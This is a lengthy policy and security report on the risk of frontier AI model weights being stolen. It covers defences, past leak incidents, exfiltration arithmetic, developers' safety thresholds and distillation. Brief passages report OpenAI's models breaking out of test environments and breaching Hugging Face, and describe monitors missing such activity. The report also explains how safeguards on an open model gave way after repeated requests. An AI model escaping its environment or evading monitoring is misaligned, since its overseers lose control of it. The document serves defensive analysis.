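In tests on Llama and Qwen models, *CloakLM* cut the share of unbroken memory ranges from more than 90% under the standard layout to less than 3%. In about eight hours, the researchers could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model stored in the standard layout, but not even 64 megabytes of one stored in the scrambled layout. The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Users saw no measurable delay, though loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte.

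The researchers call their aim "cost imposition, not secrecy". An attacker who gets the map can undo the scrambling, so the method assumes that the host machine's operating system is secure. The tests used versions of existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about *CloakLM* might find a better way to reassemble the pieces. For the attack on the connection, the researchers simulated the traffic and tried to recover only a small network of the type used for images, which is far simpler than a chatbot. *CloakLM* is a useful extra layer where confidential computing is unavailable or leaves GPU memory readable, but a poor substitute for encryption.

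### New hardware and a standard for shared weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, a sealed device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the calculations on them, so readable weights would never leave it. It would have no operating system and could not run general programs. It would accept prompts and return answers, and it would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Because it would be much simpler than an ordinary server, engineers might be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically.

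Firms developing protection against physical tampering by states estimate that the work will take another 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years away. It would need to run large models with little loss of speed, and Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the loss under 10%. Someone also has to decide who creates, holds and replaces its keys. With today's protected processors, the chip maker has that role by default, which may not suit a government or a rival company. Even a perfect module would give out answers, so it could not prevent distillation.

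The Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard for giving someone a model without losing control of it, which is closer to the problem Meta faced in 2023. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it in September 2026. It applies the key-release steps above to encrypted weights on a customer's own machines, and the developer can later withdraw access. If Meta had shared LLaMA this way, a torrent of the encrypted files would have been useless without the key, but every researcher would have needed suitable hardware.

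OPAQUE said it had run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration runs the key service and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 public tests pass, but they check only the logic of the procedure and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A developer would have to test the exchange on the machines it planned to use.

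### Which defences are in use

| Defence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Encryption of stored and moving weights | Routine |
| Trusted execution environments | Commercially available, but uncommon for running large models |
| Egress limits | In production at Anthropic |
| Inference verification | Research prototype |
| *CloakLM* | Research prototype |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview |
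| Secure weight module | Proposal |

Of the newer defences, confidential computing is the closest to wide use. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to run models this way for customers. They describe a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and working services. Companies still lack a common attestation format across chip makers, and they have to manage keys on thousands of machines. Most of the effort so far has gone into models already answering users, so training systems, which hold checkpoints and unpublished methods, are further behind.

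## Estimating the chance of a leak

There have been too few leaks to give a reliable rate, so an estimate has to rest mostly on working out how someone could reach the weights and how likely they would be to copy them before anyone intervened.

### The incidents so far

The table leaves out LLaMA and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, which earlier sections cover.

| Incident | What the outsider or insider got | Route | Who discovered it | Outcome | Weights involved? |
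|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | Confidential files, many on AI chips | Uploads to a personal cloud account | Google, in December 2023 | Conviction in January 2026 | No |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Source code and image models | Break-in to code repositories | NovelAI | Files spread by torrent | Yes |
| OpenAI staff forum, early 2023 | Details of staff discussions about AI designs | Break-in to internal messaging | OpenAI | Not public until July 2024 | No |
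| Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024 | Compressed copy of a language model | A customer's employee | Hobbyists who recognised its answers | Mistral confirmed the leak | Yes |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Misused credentials, then a breach at a cloud provider | Fireworks | Investigation continues | Yes, but incomplete |
| OpenAI engineer, October 2026 | Possibly executives' conversations | Alleged hidden recording device | Unclear | Not-guilty plea | No sign of it |
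| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts, Slack messages | Flaws in outside business software | Cathedral, and partly Anthropic's monitoring | Anthropic blocked the access | No |

Prosecutors say the Google engineer, Linwei Ding, began the uploads in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Other trade-secret disputes have also involved an employee leaving with files. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential material about its Grok models, but it did not publicly say that the material included weights.

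NovelAI sells AI-generated stories and pictures by subscription. Its image models were versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, further trained on anime art. Hobbyists were running these models at home within days of the break-in.

An anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. Other users thought its answers resembled those of Mistral's paid service. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

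TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding an eavesdropping device in a conference room used by executives, and that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

AI agents from Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached sales, HR and IT systems. Anthropic said that its weights, source code and customers' chats were safe and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It also said its monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026), which summarises a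 Washington Post story.

A month earlier, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI as part of a security test and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Neither intrusion is known to have come near any weights, so they should raise an estimate of the chance of weight theft only a little. But they show that outsiders can quickly gain initial access to leading developers' systems, and staff messages are a good place for an intruder to look for a way further in.

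The table also leaves out the distillation campaigns that US agencies warned about in September, because nobody took the model weights. The campaigns targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It mentions other breaches, including one of Microsoft's email systems.

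LLaMA does not contradict them, because it leaked through an approved recipient. Miqu is a borderline case because the customer held the file legitimately, but one of its employees seems to have abused their position.

NovelAI looks like a counterexample. Someone broke into the company's systems, and its weights were soon on a torrent. It is hard to call that anything but theft, though the model was modest and its base model was already free. Bengio and colleagues did not count it as confirmed, perhaps because the company's notice mentioned software and source code but not the weights, or because they had only leading general-purpose models in mind.

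The Fireworks breach has since made the finding less certain. The incomplete models belonged to a small number of customers, and Fireworks has not ruled out finding more damage (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Greig goes further, reporting that the intruders stole AI-related data. No customer has said publicly which models were affected. Many were probably variants of open-weight models, which make up much of what Fireworks runs. Greig reports that Notion, for instance, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models in its own product.

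As of early December 2026, there is still no public confirmation that anyone has stolen a complete frontier model. The broader claim that nobody has ever stolen model weights was doubtful in 2025 and is more doubtful now.

### Why a short list proves little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer can't detect the theft of model weights by checking whether anything is missing. If its logs are poor, it may never learn of the theft.

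A developer that does detect a breach may not disclose it. OpenAI's executives told staff about the forum breach in April 2023 but decided not to announce it, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of it 15 months later from the New York Times. The decision not to announce it was legal and perhaps reasonable, but anyone counting incidents in early 2024 would have missed this one.

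First reports also tend to understate the damage, as Fireworks' did. Its customers found out slowly. Notion heard about the incident on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that its customers' data might be affected. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the alerts never fired at Uber, which had also given Fireworks access to some of its data.

The sample is also small. Suppose five developers have each held frontier weights for four years, or 20 developer-years in total, with no known theft. If the true risk were 14% per developer per year, a clean record like this would still occur about one time in twenty, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, the record can't rule out a risk of 14% a year. If only half of all thefts became public, it couldn't rule out 28%.

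NovelAI's models and Miqu surfaced almost immediately because the people who had them wanted to share them. If a hobbyist or a vandal had stolen a frontier model, it would probably be on a torrent site by now, so the absence of one is decent evidence that they haven't. It is no evidence about theft by an intelligence agency, which would want the developer to go on thinking nothing had happened.

It is also unclear which companies to count. Including every firm with valuable weights captures the LLaMA, NovelAI and Miqu leaks, but it also adds hundreds of firms with no known leak, most of which have far weaker security than a frontier developer. Counting only frontier developers leaves a handful of companies and no confirmed theft. The resulting rates are very different, and neither is a good estimate for 2027, because attackers and defenders both have better tools than they had when those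 three models leaked.

### Access, then copying

A more useful estimate splits the problem in two and asks both questions about each route:

chance of a leak = chance of gaining access × chance of copying the weights undetected

"Undetected" here must mean that nobody notices in time to stop the copying, because a developer that discovers the theft a day after someone took the full file has still lost the weights.

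The figures below are invented, for an imaginary developer over one year, to show how the sum works.

| Route | Chance of hostile access | Chance of a full copy, given access | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to the servers that run the model | 2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Dishonest or coerced insider | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Cloud host or other partner | 3% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Careless or dishonest approved recipient | 2% | 100% | 2% |

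An approved recipient already has the file, so the developer's measures against copying do not affect the last row. Insiders have access from the start, so for them the first number is the chance that one turns hostile.

RAND's scores for the 38 routes are unsuitable for the access column because they are for single steps towards the weights at a company with only basic security. The chance of reaching the weights themselves at a well-defended developer should be lower.

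If the four routes were independent, like separate rolls of dice, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − (0.997 × 0.995 × 0.991 × 0.98) = 3.7%.

### Routes are not independent

The Fireworks breach affected several companies. According to David, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for it. At Cursor, a coding company, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from coding agents. The records contained other credentials that nobody had removed, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. Notion also lost chat transcripts.

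Rating each of these companies and each route into them separately would have missed how much depended on one supplier. In Cursor's case, one route also led to another, as the attacker started with a vendor's key and ended up able to tamper with software. Similarly, details stolen from Mercor helped outsiders find Mythos Preview. Alex Stamos, who runs security at the coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva.

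Whether the routes tend to fail together matters more for some calculations than for others, and it has little effect on the estimated chance of at least one leak. If the imaginary developer's four routes failed together as often as possible, the total would be 2%, the same as the largest row. If no two ever failed together, it would be 3.7%, the sum of the rows. The true figure lies somewhere in between, but the inputs are too uncertain for the difference to matter.

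For layers of defence, the error can be much larger. Suppose an attacker has to get past a login check and a monitoring system, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But if half of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a hijacked administrator account that controls both, they fail together about 5% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. A claim that a developer has four independent layers therefore needs evidence that they fail independently.

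Attackers also choose their route, so a developer that makes break-ins harder may see more attempts to bribe its staff. Lowering the estimate in one row of the table can therefore raise the estimate in another.

An assessor can get a better estimate by starting with events that could open several routes at once, such as a breach at a vendor or a takeover of the login system. The assessor estimates the chance of each event, then works through what an attacker could do next, step by step. This is a simple form of probabilistic risk assessment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the methods researchers have adapted for advanced AI.

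### A formula for slow theft

Copying is easier to quantify than access because it has a physical limit. Rinberg and colleagues say that the size of the weights and the predictability of a model's work and output help the defender. The attacker's main advantage is that users normally send a model an enormous number of requests, which creates plenty of traffic that could carry stolen data out.

Davis Brown and colleagues give a formula for the chance of a leak in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They assume that an attacker has already taken over the servers that run a model and can read its weights. The developer inspects outgoing data and limits it to what users need, so the attacker can get the weights out only a little at a time, inside answers sent to accounts the attacker controls. The developer has a fixed chance of detecting the theft each day, and the theft counts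 as a failure if this happens before the copy is complete.

The time needed, in days, is

T = cM ÷ (E × N × s)

and the chance of finishing before anyone notices is

(1 − p)ᵀ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a text-only service |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights | 2.88 × 10¹³ bits (1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits) |
| c | Fraction of that size left after compression | 1, or 1/32 |
| E | Data sent to each user per day | 240,000 bits (ten pages of text) |
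| N | Accounts the attacker controls | 200,000 |
| s | Share of that data usable for theft | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.001 |

The paper's text describes c as the reduction in size, which a reader could take to mean 32, but its table of values gives 1/32. Only the fraction makes sense in the formula, because with c = 32, compressing the file would make the theft take 32 times longer.

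With these values, the attacker can move 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes. An uncompressed copy would take

2.88 × 10¹³ ÷ 4.8 × 10⁹ = 6,000 days,

or more than 16 years, and the chance of going unnoticed for that long is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, about 0.2%. Compressed to 1/32 of its size, the same model would take about 188 days, and the chance of success would be 83%.

| Case | Days needed | Chance of success |
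|---|---|---|
| No compression, p = 0.001 | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| c = 1/32, p = 0.001 | 188 | 83% |
| c = 1/32, p = 0.01 | 188 | 15% |
| c = 1/32, p = 0.001, a tenth of the outgoing data | 1,875 | 15% |

The 83% is close to a worst case because Brown and colleagues present 200,000 accounts and a usable share of 0.1 as upper limits. They got the number of accounts by assuming that a service with 100 million daily users would notice if one attacker controlled more than 0.2% of them.

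The compression is also extreme, and it damages the model. The closest test was on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With slightly milder compression than 1/32, and after retraining, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 48.4% (random guessing would score about 25%). At roughly twice the file size, it lost less than two points. A thief who compressed the weights only to c = 1/16 would need 375 days and would succeed 69% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model lost more, though it also got much less retraining. The researchers have some evidence that larger models compress better, but they did not run full tests on any model near frontier size.

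Weights are easiest to protect when the model sends users only text. If each user also received one image a day, the data per user would be 51 times larger, and an attacker could smuggle out the compressed copy of the weights in under four days.

### What an assessor can do with it

The last two rows of the results are the same because, when the daily chance of detection (p) is small, the thief's chance of success depends almost entirely on p × T, where T is the number of days the theft takes. Making detection ten times more likely therefore reduces the thief's chance about as much as cutting outgoing data to a tenth. To keep that chance below about 5%, p × T has to be at least 3. If the developer has a 1% chance per day of noticing, the theft would have to take at least 300 days. If the daily chance is 0.1%, it would have to take more than eight years.

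T is much easier to check than p. An assessor can calculate T from the file size and the cap on outgoing data, both measurable. No one can measure p directly, and even a staged theft gives limited information about it. Over a 30-day exercise, a developer with p = 0.01 would notice the theft 26% of the time, and one with p = 0.001 about 3% of the time, so a single unnoticed exercise would be likely in either case. If a developer can choose between tightening the cap and raising p, the tighter cap is easier to verify.

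The assumption that p is fixed is also doubtful. It treats each day as an independent chance to catch the thief, but a monitoring system that doesn't look at a certain kind of traffic will miss the theft on all 188 days. Suppose there is an even chance that the thief has found such a blind spot, where p is zero, and that otherwise p is 0.02. The average p is still 0.01, as in the table's third row, but the thief's chance of success rises from 15% to 51%. Such blind spots are common enough. Anthropic's accidental exemption for contractors lasted eleven months, and Uber's alerts did not fire while someone used valid credentials.

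An alarm that nobody acts on should not count towards p either, because p should be the chance per day that someone both notices the copying and stops it. Axios reported that before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that they were breaking out of their test environments.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores the fact that a thief who moves more data each day is probably easier to notice. If the daily chance of detection, p, rose in proportion to the amount of data moved, going slower would not help the thief, because halving the speed would halve p but double the time needed, T. If p rose faster than that, as it would with an alarm triggered above a certain volume, going slower would help. A developer that relies on such an alarm should therefore calculate T at the highest speed that would not set it off.

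### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one route to a leak, and only the part after the break-in, so the 83% is not the chance that a frontier model leaks. If the imaginary developer's detection were as weak as p = 0.001, the first row of its table would be 2% × 83%, or 1.7%, and its total would rise from 3.7% to 5%.

Brown and colleagues also exclude insiders who can carry the weights out on a USB drive. Rinberg and colleagues, whose method for checking answers rests on similar assumptions, exclude thieves who upload the weights through a developer's laptop or steal the machine that holds them. A backup on a less protected network is another gap. In all these cases, the thief doesn't need to extract the weights through the model's answers, and the theft can take hours instead of months.

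The best available arithmetic describes smuggling a model out through a chatbot's answers, and its largest omission is leaks through approved recipients. LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through people who had permission to hold the complete file, and NovelAI's models were taken in a break-in to code repositories. Nobody is publicly known to have taken a model through a chatbot's answers, which may be because it is hard or because easier routes have been open.

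For the imaginary developer, a perfect limit on outgoing data would remove the first row of the table and lower the total from 3.7% to 3.4%. No longer giving outsiders their own copies would lower it to 1.7%. These figures depend on invented inputs, and a developer with no outside recipients would get a different answer. But a developer would benefit from filling in every row, even roughly and with wide ranges, before spending a year improving one.

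## How much protection a model needs

The risk depends on both the chance of a leak and the harm a leaked copy could do, and that harm varies enormously between models. LLaMA's leak did little damage because the model was weak, but a leak of a model that can break into well-defended networks could be a disaster. Strong security takes years to build and slows research down, so developers and regulators have to decide which models need it.

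### Estimating the harm

An assessor should test a model without its safeguards, because anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards. The assessor should then find out who could afford to run the model, what similar open-weight models already offer, and how long its advantage will last. The best public figures on these points concern hacking and come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

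AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and they repeated the request until it complied.

The testers gave each model 70 short tasks on individual skills, then had it attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

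| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. It trusts the network results less because it has only a few networks. They also have no active defenders, so a good score does not mean a model could break into a defended company.

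Computing costs would stop very few attackers. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A thief with a stolen model would first have to rent or buy a large server, and would probably pay more per token because one person rarely keeps such a server busy. A single attack would still be cheap. Cost is a bigger obstacle to uses that need thousands of copies running at once, such as automating AI research. Only a state or a large company could afford those uses.

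The gap between open and closed models also helps show how long a leak matters. If an open-weight model will match a closed one six months after its release, a leak on release day gives attackers six months with abilities they would not otherwise have had, while a leak five months after release gives them only one. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), security researchers say this may still give companies an edge over attackers who use open models.

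The figure of 4 to 7 months supports only limited conclusions. AISI ran its tests before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and it warned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar gap of 4 to 8 months for general performance in December 2025, but a general score is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

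### What triggers stronger security

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. The developer chooses the abilities in advance, tests each new model for them, and tightens security when a model reaches the threshold. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 companies, most of them set such thresholds.

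Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but the company added rules for its Astra model in August 2026. The entry for Meta describes its framework as it stood in 2025.

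| Developer | Ability that triggers protection | Security commitment | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards or better | Individuals and small teams |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; recommends roughly SL4 for the industry | Well-resourced groups, in the recommendation only |
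| Anthropic | Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Ambitious security research and monitoring of all critical AI development; recommends roughly SL4 for the industry | Top-tier states, in the recommendation only |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Security controls, including independent audits | None specified |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in hacking | Isolated testing, stronger protection and encryption of weights, more monitoring | None specified |
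| Google DeepMind | Critical abilities that people could misuse, for example in hacking or weapons | "Security Level 2+" | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Meta | "Critical" ability to bring about a catastrophe, such as automated break-ins at well-defended companies | Access for a small number of experts only | None specified |

Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model would count as automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the speed of progress. But Anthropic does not promise SL4, RAND's level for stopping most state operations, for such a model. It says it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

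Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This argument is stronger against pausing than against security, because a developer that secures its weights also keeps them from its rivals, and so benefits even if no other developer does the same. Security also slows its research, which is presumably what worries Anthropic.

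OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how hard it is to plan protection ahead, because the company was still settling the details for a Critical model when it already had one. A model is Critical at hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not specified its response to Critical abilities. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could no longer rule out such abilities in Astra. The company tightened security and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new rules. *Path to Astra* shows that by 1 September it had concluded that the model was Critical.

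Google DeepMind describes attackers most clearly because it refers to RAND's levels. The new "2+" standard in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. RAND assigns roughly those attackers to SL3, so the name probably means Google has adopted only some of SL3's measures. The company also now starts assessing some risks before a model reaches a critical level, which could give its security staff more warning.

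### What developers had promised by 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher did most of the initial scoring, a second scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it treated completely and in an exemplary way. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

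Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Among the criteria for measures that reduce risk, scores varied most on containment, which means security that keeps a model from being stolen or from copying itself out:

| Developer | Score for containment measures |
|---|---|
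| Amazon | 74% |
| Microsoft | 49% |
| Anthropic | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Meta | 10% |
| xAI | 0% |
| Naver | 0% |

Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Anthropic and OpenAI described their protection for less dangerous models in detail but were vague about the most dangerous ones, where the details matter most.

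A separate criterion covered how clearly each company defined its security goal. Meta scored 75% and OpenAI 10%, almost the reverse of what one would expect from the table. Meta had described its goal but said little about how to reach it, while OpenAI had listed measures without saying how much security would be enough. A regulator needs both the goal and the measures to judge whether a company has kept its word.

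Few companies offered evidence that their measures worked. Amazon scored 50% on this criterion because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside checking, and each scored 25%.

These scores rate documents, so a company with excellent security and a short framework would score badly, while a company with a detailed framework could score well without following it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised to share. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which got the top score of 90% for defining its security goals. Anthropic and Google have both replaced the versions that were scored, so the scores are a better guide to what was missing in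 2025 than to how the companies rank now.

### The case for strict protection

Supporters of strict protection point first to misuse, which a developer can no longer stop once the weights are out. The Center for AI Safety's summer 2026 newsletter *AISN #78* argues that defenders cannot rely on access to the same model to protect them, because attack is usually easier than defense. If someone used AI to release a deadly pathogen, others could use AI to develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

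National security is the second concern. Anthropic warns that automated research in areas such as weapons, energy and AI could quickly upset the global balance of power. Google DeepMind, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, argues that a thief could use a model that is good at AI research to build more powerful ones. The damage from such a theft would therefore grow over time, whereas the damage from a stolen hacking model shrinks as defenders fix the flaws. A government that feared losing its lead this way might also rush its own projects and take less care over safety.

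Defences can take years to build. RAND thought that defending against the strongest states might take five years, and the Center for AI Safety thinks AI is advancing much faster than computer security. Warnings can come very late. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra overnight, after a few days of new test results. A company that waits for a model to cross a threshold before it starts on buildings, special chips and staff vetting will have a dangerous model and weak security for years, unless it stops work. This seems to be the strongest reason to invest early, and it holds even if today's models are fairly harmless.

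### The case for restraint

Critics of strict protection argue that a stolen model gives criminals little new if anyone can download one that is nearly as good. Some developers accept a version of this reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. The logic is sound for one company at one moment, but Stelling and colleagues point out that standards can sink across the whole industry if every developer measures itself against the others.

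Keeping a model's weights secret also gives up the benefits of releasing them. AISI worries about the risks of open-weight models but lists their advantages too: people can run them privately, adapt them to their own work, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open models with enabling breakthrough research but warns that nobody can recall them after release. It rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

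In July 2026 more than 50 companies signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter shared by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories argued that open models spread the benefits of AI and keep the market competitive. At the time, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which many US companies use. The signatories accepted a separate role for "frontier-scale capability" and did not ask developers to publish everything.

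Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a more political argument in the Wall Street Journal the same summer, writing that it "seems dangerous" to believe that an extreme concentration of power is the only safe path. If a few companies or governments hold the only copies of the most capable models, everyone else has to trust them.

Security measures also delay work and cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The largest planned run of that kind was still on hold when OpenAI published the piece in August. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. These measures were meant mainly to stop OpenAI's own models from breaking out, as they had in July. Protecting weights alone would therefore take less time and computing power, but isolated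 networks and tighter permissions serve both purposes.

The arguments about openness and power are mostly about whether developers should publish their models and whether governments should let them, and less about how well a company should guard a model it has decided to keep. If an intelligence agency steals the weights in secret, that doesn't help open research or make power less concentrated. The argument about added risk also applies to theft, and a developer should take it seriously for any model that the public can already match.

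It is much weaker for a model that is well ahead. How long the lead lasts and whether defenders use it then matter most. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) adds that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the government could be examining closed models for dangerous abilities while an open model with the same abilities is released unchecked.

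### Distillation as a way around weight security

The main objection to relying on weight security is that a rival may not need the weights, because it can distill the model instead. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale in a joint advisory.

The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had been extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. They also allegedly used grey-market middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around limits on where US companies offer their services. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI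 models* reports that Moonshot allegedly used 18 US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

The Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Some of the public evidence is thin. OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in July and linked part of it to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard proof. The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy. This is harder to establish than the fact that distillation happened, because records of questions and answers cannot show how much they contributed to a finished model.

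Distillation can copy much of what a model shows in its answers, such as how it writes code or works through a problem, and it copies more if the answers include the model's full reasoning. In a test that 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes, OpenAI trained some copies of a base model on complete reasoning and others on only final answers and the summaries that users get. The copies trained on complete reasoning generally scored higher on hacking tests. This explains why the operators of a distillation campaign in July sought the reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that they manipulated the models into revealing it, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

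Limits on outgoing data are almost useless against this. Ten billion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 40 gigabytes, which is a small fraction of a large weights file, and they are sent out as answers that customers have paid for. OpenAI responds by closing accounts, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元.

Distillation weakens the case for protecting weights. If it helps open-weight developers catch up in months, even a perfectly guarded model loses its lead quickly, and the copies lack its safeguards. The models that AISI tested came from two of the six companies. A developer that spends heavily on protecting its weights but lets anyone query its best model at scale has probably divided its security budget badly.

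Stealing a model's weights gives a thief much more than distilling the model, which means training another model on its outputs. A stolen model has its full capabilities immediately, while distillation takes time, a lot of computing power and a good model to start from. The developer can detect and interrupt a distillation campaign, and it can withhold the reasoning that makes the best training material. Anyone who holds the weights can generate that reasoning without limit, so theft would also make distillation easier. Outsiders cannot distill a model until they can query it, and the most capable models often spend months inside a company before release. During that period, weight security provides most of the protection.

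### Two models, two levels of protection

Suppose a developer has just finished two models and plans to sell access to both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability without safeguards | About the same as GLM-5.2 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems on its own |
| Cost of one long attack | Tens of dollars | Perhaps hundreds of dollars |
| Lead over open-weight models | One month | Six months |
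| Extra damage from misuse, per month of lead | $10 million | $500 million |
| Total extra damage from a leak at release | $10 million | $3 billion |

The damage figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. Suppose also that each model has a 4% chance of leaking around its release, and that the developer could cut this to 1% by spending $20 million on better security. That reduction is worth 3% of $3 billion, or $90 million, for Model B, and 3% of $10 million, or $300,000, for Model A.

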